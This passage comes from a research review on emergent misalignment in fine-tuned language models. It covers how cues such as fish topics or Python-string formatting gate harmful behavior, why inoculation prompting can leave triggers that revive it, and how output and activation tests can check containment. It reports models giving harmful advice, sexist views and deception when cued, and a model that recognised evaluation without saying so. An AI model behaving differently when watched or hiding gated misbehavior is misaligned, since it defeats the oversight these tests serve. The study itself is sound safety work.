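The first dataset came from 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and all the other recipes were safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models the usual questions in two versions, one generic and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

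GPT-4o fine-tuned on data with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The model also scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test didn't reveal the problem either.

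In GPT-4.1, the fish cue only partly controlled the misbehavior. The model gave some misaligned answers to generic questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous, and more at 30%, though the cue still raised the rate.

### Insecure code and harmless chat

The effects were much larger in the second experiment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mix of the original insecure-code examples and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the eight questions with and without a coding cue. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The questions were still unrelated to programming.

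Without the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.4% in every mixture, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the cue, reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate only slightly, from 25.0% to 22.3%, and GPT-4.1's rate from 43.3% to 31.2%. Some misalignment remained in mixtures with only 5% insecure code.

Cues other than a Python string can also trigger misbehavior. Placing the question in a code template raised the rate of misbehavior, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was fine-tuned on a mixture containing bad security advice, the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" was enough to trigger it, though few testers would think to try that request.

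Training on harmless data afterward worked better than mixing it in. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original model's rate was zero. The difference is real but small, roughly ten answers in 2,400, and most of them came from a couple of questions. The 0.41% rate is far below the 22.3% measured after mixing.

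Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that used a realistic setting and found that more misalignment remained after safety training. The researchers gave chat-based safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Its misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

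### How a cue can become a gate

A small example with invented numbers shows why harmless data might produce this pattern. Suppose a layer receives an input x made up of two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. A rank-1 update adds a generally harmful direction u at strength v·x.

The bad examples all contain the cue, so they require v·(1, 1) = 3. The shortest vector that satisfies this is (1.5, 1.5), which adds u at strength 1.5 even without the cue. Mixing in harmless examples without the cue adds the requirement v·(1, 0) = 0, and only (0, 3) meets both. The update now adds u at strength 0 on prompts without the cue and still at strength 3 on any prompt with it, whatever the subject. The harmless data has changed which prompts the update affects, but it hasn't changed u.

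Models may learn to misbehave only when a cue is present even if their fine-tuning data contains no harmless examples. Saxena fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone, with every prompt asking for the answer inside start and end tags. On the usual general questions, 0.0% to 1.0% of answers were misaligned without that instruction, compared with 12.2% to 22.8% with it. Models fine-tuned without the tags had rates of 9.5% to 23.5%, so the cue restored roughly the usual amount of broad misbehavior.

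The two-number example is consistent with this if the cue is prominent. If prompts with the cue are (1, 3), the shortest vector that reaches a strength of 3 is (0.3, 0.9), which gives a strength of only 0.3 without the cue. Favoring small updates would then be enough to make training rely mostly on the cue.

Saxena's cues also still worked when reworded. In one Qwen model, 21.8% of answers were misaligned with the original instruction, compared with 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases. Misbehavior was much less confined to cued prompts for risky financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without a cue.

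### Prompts that excuse the behavior

The educational control, in which users request insecure code for a class, has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the eight questions in a note about preparing class materials. The rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate reached only 0.3%.

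Inoculation prompting applies the same idea more systematically. Developers add an instruction requesting the bad behavior to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. A model already told to misbehave should have less to learn from an example of misbehavior. Two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. The method can suppress one trait while leaving another mostly intact. In a toy experiment where training encouraged playful, brief answers, Wichers and colleagues asked for brevity during training and got a model that was almost as playful as usual but hardly any briefer.

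Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated models still learn the behavior. They trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model behaved well by default, but it became misaligned when told "You are evil" and, to some degree, when told "You write secure code." Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar GPT-4.1 models with prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Those prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

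The training data in one experiment mixed 90 harmless answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 shared a formatting instruction. When a prompt included that instruction and asked for the model's name, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this answer in nine of ten runs. Repeating that prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," produced the answer at substantial rates.

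Some of this is sensitivity to system prompts. The models without inoculation called themselves Hitler 69% of the time when told to be funny while roleplaying, so that cue's effect doesn't depend on inoculation. Results also varied with the wording. Models trained with a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, called themselves Hitler only when the test prompt was very close to the one used in training.

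In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the model's activations just before it began to answer were between many test prompts and the inoculated training examples. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the amount of misalignment a prompt brought back was 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of the text. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that a certain internal state triggers the misbehavior and that quite different wordings can produce that state. This would explain why a prompt about secure code can act like one about being evil.

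Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern when they inoculated models against a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. Activations again predicted which prompts revived the habit (0.90), while text similarity did not (−0.24). Gating therefore isn't specific to misalignment. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that models often tie traits to patterns their training prompts share. Removing an inoculation prompt at test time also removes one of those patterns, so part of inoculation's apparent benefit may come from the change of context.

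### Training on a model's own answers

Anthropic's use of inoculation differs from these experiments in two ways that might matter. Its reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it generated itself, and those answers include written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated each condition with ordinary fine-tuning. One of their datasets, "obvious lies," pairs confidently wrong answers to trivia questions with an inoculation prompt that asks for such answers.

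The table shows misaligned answers to the eight general questions when the prompt contains the training cue. The cue is the exact inoculation prompt for the obvious-lies dataset and a note about preparing a class for the other datasets.

| Fine-tuned model | Training data | Another model's answers (%) | Its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Obvious lies | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Obvious lies | 18.4 | 2.1 |
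| Qwen3-32B | Obvious lies | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for a class | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for a class | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice for a class | 3.3 | 1.3 |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek a lot in some settings but hardly helped Qwen with obvious lies. A model may learn little from answers it would have given anyway, which could explain part of the benefit. It can't explain all of it for insecure code, because GPT-4.1 still became broadly misaligned when it trained on its own insecure code without the educational framing, and 28.7% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned.

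Including reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek's rate under the exact inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The 6.3% comes from the same answers with the reasoning removed, which makes it a fairer baseline than the 18.4% in the table. Qwen3-32B again did not benefit, with a rate of 17.0%. Neither condition can be relied on to remove the problem in a new model.

### A narrow rule or a gated disposition

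A model that misbehaves only when a cue is present may have learned a narrow rule, such as "put poison in fish recipes," or it may have a broad disposition to be harmful that it acts on only when fish come up. Both explanations predict poisoned fish recipes, safe chicken recipes and normal answers to a bored user. Their predictions differ for prompts that contain the cue but ask for something the training never covered.

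Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues produced ordinary emergent misalignment, including harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception. A model that had learned only the narrow rule should give harmless advice about making money in the maritime industry. A model trained to write insecure code, when asked to give its views on gender roles in a Python string, should write its normal views there. One model trained on educational insecure code instead replied that women belong in the kitchen. Its training dataset of flawed programs contains no such opinion and nothing as bad. The most natural explanation is that the cue gives access to something more general than the narrow rule.

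The scoring makes this more convincing. Dubiński and colleagues excluded recipes from the fish results and, in most of the coding experiments, excluded substantial code. The misaligned answers are therefore not simply the trained behavior turning up in odd places. (Like the similar exclusions described earlier, these can understate failures of containment.)

Saxena's result is probably the clearest evidence, because start and end tags have no connection with medicine or harm. Inside the tags, the models gave harmful answers even to questions that weren't medical, which goes beyond a narrow rule like "give bad medical advice inside tags."

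Calling the misbehavior "broad" still needs some qualification. When GPT-4.1 trained on another model's insecure code for a class, three of the eight questions accounted for nearly all of its 8.0% rate: gender roles (30.4%), the model's one wish (16.5%) and what it would do as ruler of the world (14.4%). The other five averaged about half a percent. The fish evidence is even weaker, because the rates are low and a dangerous suggestion for a fishing trip is fairly similar to a dangerous fish recipe.

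If a model had learned a narrow rule, then with the cue present it would keep writing insecure code or poisoning fish recipes, but would answer everything else as a suitable reference model does under the same cue. This would have to hold even for cues very close to the training prompts, which should trigger the misbehavior most strongly. Finding that only a few exact phrases work would not be enough evidence, because it would show that few cues trigger the misbehavior without showing how broad that misbehavior is. For example, few prompts made the models trained with the second Hitler inoculation prompt call themselves Hitler, but some other prompts still raised their rate of misaligned answers from 2% to as much as 13%.

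### What the interventions achieve

A gated disposition is still better than an ungated one. GPT-4.1 models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of ordinary prompts and 64.1% of prompts with the note about a class. With the educational framing in training, those rates were 0.2% and 8.0%, so the framing removed most of the misbehavior even when the cue was present. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

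Later versions of inoculation prompting try to keep unrelated prompts from triggering the misbehavior. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, put the inoculation prompt only on the bad examples and paired a small set of clean examples with varied prompts, including some that negate the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, unrelated prompts brought out less of the unwanted trait than after ordinary inoculation. Broad misalignment also fell in the three setups that used harmful advice. The models still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly asked them to.

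Africa and Holmes replaced the English inoculation prompt with a new vocabulary item that users can't type, and removed it before deployment. A Qwen model trained this way on dangerous sports advice gave 0.1% misaligned answers when prompted with the English version, compared with 32% under the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. But an attacker with access to the weights could search for strings that revived much of the behavior in two of the three models tested. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behavior behind inputs that users can't reach rather than deleting it. Such methods may also remain vulnerable to accidental cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special quarantine token in its training prompts and found that every test prompt resembling the training prompts raised misalignment, though none contained the token.

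These results also matter for Interleaving++, which came closest to containment among the safeguards Kaczér and colleagues tested and which, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, is a form of data mixing. Its low rates of misbehavior on general questions could therefore come from a narrow solution or from a gate, where the model misbehaves only when a cue is present. Interleaving++ still needs to be tested with cues from the harmful data.

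### Why separated weights leave the question open

A rank-1 adapter adds the vector b at strength a·x, where x is the adapter's input, so a corresponds to the gate and b to the gated behavior. A narrow rule and a gated disposition could share the same a, which responds only to fish or Python strings. They would differ in whether later layers convert b into the mention of a poisonous ingredient or into harmful behavior in general. The two can have the same rank, update length and cosine with other task vectors. Unloading the adapter removes either one completely.

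Measurements that take inputs into account can also fail if those inputs lack the cue. In the two-number example, the update (0, 3) has no effect on ordinary prompts, so its Jacobian product J(x)τ is zero and a disentanglement test on ordinary questions would give a perfect score. But when someone asks for a Python string, it adds the harmful direction at full strength.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) come close to a direct test with real weights in *Inoculation Adapters*. They first trained a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on data that mixed wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second. Because the first adapter already supplied the unwanted trait, training pushed the second one less toward learning it.

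The researchers tested three versions. The plain version kept the first adapter fully on during training. The other two used trainable gates to vary its strength from input to input, and one of those also gated the second adapter. The researchers removed the first adapter and any gates from all three before deployment, so the versions were equally separate by the standard of clean removal. They then searched for harmless prompts that brought the unwanted trait back, such as negations of an inoculation prompt or mentions of the training subject. Across three setups, the plain version had no new triggers. The version with one set of gates had weak triggers in one setup. The version that gated both adapters had clear triggers in two, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

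## Testing containment by comparing outputs

Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether misbehavior stays in its domain, so a test of containment should compare the functions that the models compute. Each function maps a prompt to a probability distribution over answers.

### A criterion in function space

For a prompt x, let p_ft(·|x) be the fine-tuned model's distribution over complete answers, and let p_ref(·|x) be the reference model's. The divergence at x is

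D(x) = KL( p_ft(·|x) ‖ p_ref(·|x) )

To estimate D(x), a tester samples answers from the fine-tuned model, runs both models over each answer, and adds up the KL divergence between their next-word predictions at every position. The average of these totals is the estimate, and computing it doesn't require a judge.

A containment claim must also state a set of prompts outside the training domain and a tolerance ε. It could claim that D(x) is below ε on average, for 99% of the prompts, or for all of them. A model can satisfy one of these versions and fall far short of another. The table gives the mean, 99th percentile and maximum of D(x), in nats, for three invented fine-tunes of a reference model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries.

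| Invented fine-tune | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 90% of answers with "Sure" instead of 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Gives harmful answers 1% of the time on every prompt | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Always gives harmful answers on 1 prompt in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 11.5 |

The harmless change of style has by far the highest average. The fine-tune that fails completely on a few prompts has the lowest average, and its failures don't show up in the 99th percentile either. They show up in the maximum, but only if the declared set includes one of those prompts. In a real model, the maximum might also just come from the prompt where the style changed most.

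The order of the two models in D(x) matters too. KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the first model, so D(x) is large when the fine-tuned model gives answers that the reference almost never gives. Swapping the models would lower the second row from 0.06 to 0.01. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measures the divergence in both directions, in each case on text written by the first model. It also averages the divergence separately over hallucinated and supported details, which helps locate the change.

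Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use an identity that separates harm from style. If q is the reference model's rate of harmful answers and P the fine-tuned model's, then

D = d(P‖q) + P·K_harmful + (1 − P)·K_harmless

Here d(P‖q) is the KL divergence between the two rates. K_harmful measures how the mix of harmful answers changed, and K_harmless does the same for harmless ones. The switch to "Sure" contributes only to the last term.

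None of the terms can be negative, so d(P‖q) can't exceed D, and a low divergence limits the rate of harmful answers. If the reference gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and D is 0.05 nats, the fine-tuned model's rate is at most about 2.3%. At 1.35 nats, the limit is about 28%, which is too high to be reassuring, so someone has to judge the answers unless the divergence is very low.

### Divergence on ordinary prompts

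Real fine-tunes can diverge from the original model by 1.35 nats or more at a single token. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compared two training methods on the opening messages of 256 conversations from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. At the first token of the reply, the divergence averaged 1.35 nats for the paper's own method and 2.44 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

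Each model also answered 16 ordinary prompts. Models trained with the paper's own method answered 14 to 16 of them normally. The supervised models answered 0 to 9 normally, and their most common failure was to stop after their reasoning without replying. Their average divergence was 1.8 times as high, which would not by itself have shown that they were mostly broken.

Comparing whole answers takes more compute than comparing first tokens, but it is much more reliable, because first-token measurements depend heavily on what the first token is. With the default template in that experiment, the original model opened a block of reasoning with probability 0.999, so the first token carried almost no information about the reply. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared a single model's first words across sets of prompts to search for a hidden trigger. The divergence mostly reflected whether replies began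 with "Sorry", and the method gave no reliable signal.

### Two reference models

The reference can be the original model or a harmless fine-tune of the same format, and Domingues and colleagues provide the best evidence for using both. For each kind of misbehavior, they converted the original rate r and the fine-tuned rate r′ into a shift:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves at every opportunity. On a bank of 3,202 prompts, excluding those from each training domain, the average shift was 0.233 for harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for their harmless controls.

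For deception, the harmful fine-tunes shifted by 0.429 and the controls by −0.114. The effect of the harmful answers is the difference between these shifts, 0.543. Comparing the harmful fine-tunes only with the original model would understate it, because harmless training made the models less deceptive.

A harmless fine-tune can also be a misleading reference. A Ministral model trained on secure code had a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. An insecure-code model with the same shift would look fully contained compared with that control, even though both were far from the original model. Secure code was the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, which is a good reason to match prompts exactly.

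Harmless fine-tunes can also help set the tolerance. If a developer trains two of them with different random seeds, the divergence between them indicates how much change to expect from chance alone. With a tolerance below that level, almost any fine-tune would fail the test.

Side effects seem to be common among publicly shared fine-tunes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested 213 public adapters for two models on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge rated compliance from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the original model's average in each category. Only 44% to 65% of the adapter-category pairs in their test sets were labeled "largely unchanged". The rest had become safer or riskier, though some of those changes may have been deliberate.

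Simply asking a fine-tuned model how its safety had changed worked poorly. On unseen Qwen adapters, the answers gave the right direction of change 12.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The benchmark is also limited as a test of containment, because harmful requests mainly measure whether a model complies, not whether it gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

Testing with a broad set of prompts also requires more than one measure of harm. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, averaged over eight base models. Yet discrimination shifted by 0.18 in the code models, and deception shifted by 0.31 in the mathematics models. Results on the eight questions correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), so the questions are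 a reasonable first check, but the shifts they missed make them a poor basis for declaring a model contained.

### Whether the narrow behavior survives

The two models that looked most resistant in that benchmark may not have learned the misbehavior. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001 across 13 harmful datasets, and Gemma-4-31B had 0.079. Two of the datasets trained behaviors that the benchmark also measures, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After training on hallucinated answers, the shift in hallucination was 0.974 for Llama-3.3-70B but 0.010 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B. After training on the sycophancy dataset, the shift in sycophancy was also small for both models, at 0.053 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

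The check is coarse because only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions were left after the researchers removed subjects that appeared in training. It also doesn't show whether the models misbehaved on the subjects they trained on. Still, neither model should be called contained on this evidence. For Qwen3.8-27B, Domingues and colleagues suggest an architectural reason: their LoRA adapters left unchanged a large part of the machinery that combines information across words.

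A containment test should set a minimum rate for the narrow behavior before anyone looks at results on other subjects. For a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, the developer could require bad advice on at least half of held-out medical questions. If the model falls short, the test is void, regardless of how the model behaves on other subjects.

### Extending the disentanglement error

The disentanglement error of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leaves out inputs that belong to no task, although their definition covers them. Adding a term for those inputs would repair this. Let μ₀ be a distribution over prompts outside every task:

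ξ₀(α₁, α₂) = E_{x∼μ₀} [ dist( f(x; θ₀), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

In the three-number illustration, the new term would be nonzero for the two leaking updates, because they add a harmful direction on the general input, and zero for the contained pair. Setting α₂ to 0 tests the medical update alone.

For a language model, D(x) can serve as the distance, with the fine-tuned model as the first argument. Touayouch and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It treats the models symmetrically and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This limit makes averages more stable, but it also hides rare, severe failures. If the hypothetical fine-tune always fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, those failures would add less than 0.0007 nats to the average.

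Using a harmless fine-tune as the reference means replacing f(x; θ₀) with f(x; θ₀ + ατ_h), where τ_h is the harmless task vector and α is the same strength. Strengths above 1 are worth trying because scaling can expose a broad solution that a model has learned only weakly. Large strengths can disrupt any model, so the harmless vector needs the same scaling.

### What 800 clean answers establish

Suppose that a model gives misaligned answers at a true rate r. The chance that n independent answers include none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

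r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 800 answers are clean, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.37%. Dubiński and colleagues collected 800 answers by asking each of eight questions 100 times, so the bound applies to the average rate over those eight questions. For any single question, 100 clean answers give an upper bound of only about 3%. The answers give no bound for questions that weren't asked.

The model trained on poisonous fish recipes passed such a test, despite its 8.7% failure rate on the fishing-trip question. Assume that 1% of real prompts carry a cue like this and that 8.7% of the answers to them are misaligned. The overall rate is then

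0.01 × 0.087 = 0.00087

or 0.087%. The chance that 800 random prompts turn up nothing is (1 − 0.00087)⁸⁰⁰, which is almost exactly one half. A tester who found nothing could correctly report a rate below 0.37% and still have missed the problem.

The 8.7% rate is also the highest of the three that the researchers highlighted for this model. For each rate, the table shows how many prompts a tester would need for a 95% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer.

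| Misaligned answers when the cue is present (%) | Random prompts, 1% with the cue | Prompts that all carry the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 3,440 | 33 |
| 4.3 | 6,970 | 69 |
| 1.4 | 21,400 | 213 |

False alarms are a further problem with large random samples. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a sample of 3,440 will contain about three false alarms, about as many as the three real failures expected. Running the reference model on the same prompts gives an estimate of the false alarms, but the counts are so small that someone should also read the flagged answers.

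### Choosing prompts by cue and distance

Nearly all randomly sampled prompts lack the cue. A tester who has seen the training data can instead list features that might act as cues, such as the data's subjects, output formats, system prompts and descriptions of the user. Testing 20 candidates with 40 prompts each still takes 800 prompts in total. If one of the candidates is the real cue and triggers misalignment 8.7% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer rises from 50% to 97%. If the real cue isn't on the list, the test may do no better than random sampling.

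Each prompt with a cue should be paired with a matching prompt without it, as in the pair "bored on a road trip" and "bored on a fishing trip" from Dubiński and colleagues. Otherwise, a higher rate on the cued prompts might only mean that those questions were more provocative. Prompts should also be grouped by task, because *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that misalignment usually transferred most strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data.

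When testers cannot guess the cue, a prompt's distance from the training data is a useful guide. Li and colleagues found that harm tends to fall as this distance grows. They compare each prompt's activations in the original model with the average for the training prompts, so a tester can sort the prompts before any fine-tuning. An average over a mixed dataset could miss a cue found in a small part of it, so it would be sensible to measure the distance to the harmful examples separately. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterward.

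Many ordinary prompts can't reveal much because they leave little room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues dealt with this by having a small model answer 2,000 chatbot prompts under an instruction to be evil, then keeping the 822 whose answers a judge scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. That concentrates the test where harm is possible, but it also means that the resulting rate no longer describes ordinary use. To recover an overall rate from any test that samples some groups more heavily, weight each group's rate rₛ by its share of real prompts wₛ:

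r = Σₛ wₛrₛ

The shares are often guesses, as the 1% above was. Estimating how often users will encounter a failure depends on them, but finding the failure doesn't.

Adding prompts usually provides more information than sampling more answers to the same prompts. Haseeb and Tahir sampled eight answers to each of 168 prompts, 1,344 in total. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed figure), the 1,344 answers would carry about as much information as 300 independent ones.

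### Rare answers to a single prompt

Repeated sampling matters when a model usually answers a prompt safely but on rare occasions does not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

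Ten thousand answers per prompt is impractical for a broad test, so the team used importance sampling. They steered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled k answers y from the steered model, and corrected for the steering:

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) Σ [ p_model(y) / p_steered(y) ] · harm(y)

Here harm(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If steering makes a particular harmful answer 50 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one fiftieth. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

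Reichherzer and colleagues use the fine-tune's own effect instead of a steering vector. For a model trained toward failure, their amplified version gives the next word w a probability proportional to

p_ref(w) · [ p_ft(w) / p_ref(w) ]^α

Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and higher values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. The researchers label about 1,000 answers at a value of α where failures are common, then extrapolate back to estimate the failure rate at α = 1. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Most of their work ran the method in reverse, on fine-tunes meant to make code more secure. All of it used short coding tasks and one 8-billion-parameter model, so the method's accuracy on open-ended advice is unknown.

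For containment, amplification is most promising as a check for broad but weak misbehavior. It can't replace a search for cues. If a gate keeps the fine-tuned and reference models identical on a prompt without the cue, the ratio in brackets is 1 for every word and stays 1 when raised to any power.

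## Testing containment inside the model

A fine-tune can change a model's activations without changing its sampled answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers once its activation along a harmful direction in the residual stream reaches 0.7. If a fine-tune added 0.5 on every unrelated prompt, the answers to those prompts would all be harmless, but a tester could still measure the 0.5. If a little more training added another 0.2, the model would start giving harmful answers.

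Activations can also contain information that does not appear in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some conversations, the model's activations indicated that it recognized it was being evaluated, although its answers never mentioned this. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so tests based only on text may detect less.

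A gated update may leave the model's activations unchanged when the hidden cue is missing, so tests inside the model need cued prompts as much as output tests do.

Four tests are useful, from weakest to strongest: measuring how far activations shift on unrelated text, projecting the shift onto a misalignment direction, amplifying or removing it, and trying to make the misbehavior return.

### Activation shifts on unrelated text

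Let h_ft(x) and h_ref(x) be the residual streams of the fine-tuned and reference models at the same layer and position of a text x. The shift is

δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_ref(x)

If the shift after the last layer is zero at every position of a prompt and its answer, and fine-tuning didn't change the final step from activations to words, the two models assign the same probabilities to that answer. In narrow fine-tunes, the shift is usually far from zero.

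In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrow fine-tunes, including six emergent-misalignment models. They averaged the shift in middle-layer activations between the base and fine-tuned models over 10,000 passages of ordinary text, using only the first five tokens of each. To read the average shift, they inserted it into a short prompt in place of a normal activation and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments", even though the passages were unrelated to finance.

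The researchers then asked a language-model agent to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the traces and five test prompts, the agent identified the broad objective of 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

These traces show that narrow fine-tuning changes how a model processes unrelated text, but not that the model misbehaves on that text. Training a model to love cats left an equally readable trace, with words such as "cat" and "kitty". Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly. In fine-tunes that taught false facts, they replaced the part of the activations along the average shift with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the training data in all three models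 tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. So in those two models, the shift had made predictions outside the training domain slightly worse, but there was no sign of harmful behavior.

A faint or missing trace isn't very reassuring either, because it may mean only that the training data was varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the false-fact data in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 at identifying the objective. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed in harmless data, and the resulting models looked aligned until a prompt contained a cue.

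The shift is more informative when a tester compares it with the shift on the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this for three combinations of model, harmful dataset and evaluation questions. They took the mean μ of the shifts on training prompts and the 128 directions v₁, …, v₁₂₈ along which those shifts varied most, then used them to rebuild the shift on each evaluation prompt:

δ̂(x) = μ + Σⱼ [ (δ(x) − μ)·vⱼ ] vⱼ

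At the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt and actual shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning therefore shifted activations on unrelated prompts in much the same directions as on training prompts, before the model began its answer. The rebuilt shifts matched the actual ones more closely for prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning.

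We would expect this if the training had taught the model to treat the two kinds of prompt alike. But a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a shift's squared length unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run the comparison on a harmless fine-tune. Training on good financial advice might also move all prompts in similar directions.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, show how much that control matters. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and the other with safe answers to the same questions. They then measured the shift along seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. The shift from safe answers was 72% as long as the shift from dangerous answers in Llama, and 65% as long in Qwen. Yet the models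 trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the models trained on dangerous answers.

A fine-tuned model fails this test if its activations shift more on unrelated prompts than those of a matched harmless fine-tune. That shows training on the harmful answers changed something outside their domain, though not necessarily for the worse. A pass shows that the overall shift on those prompts and at that layer was no larger than harmless training would cause, but a small shift in a harmful direction could still matter.

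### Projecting the shift onto a misalignment direction

To check whether a shift points toward misbehavior, a tester can project it onto a misalignment direction v̂ of length 1:

s(x) = δ(x)·v̂

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed "persona vectors". To find each vector, they compared a model's activations when it was told to show a trait, such as being evil, with its activations when it was told to suppress that trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict and control the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produces. They come from the original model, so a developer can compute them before fine-tuning.

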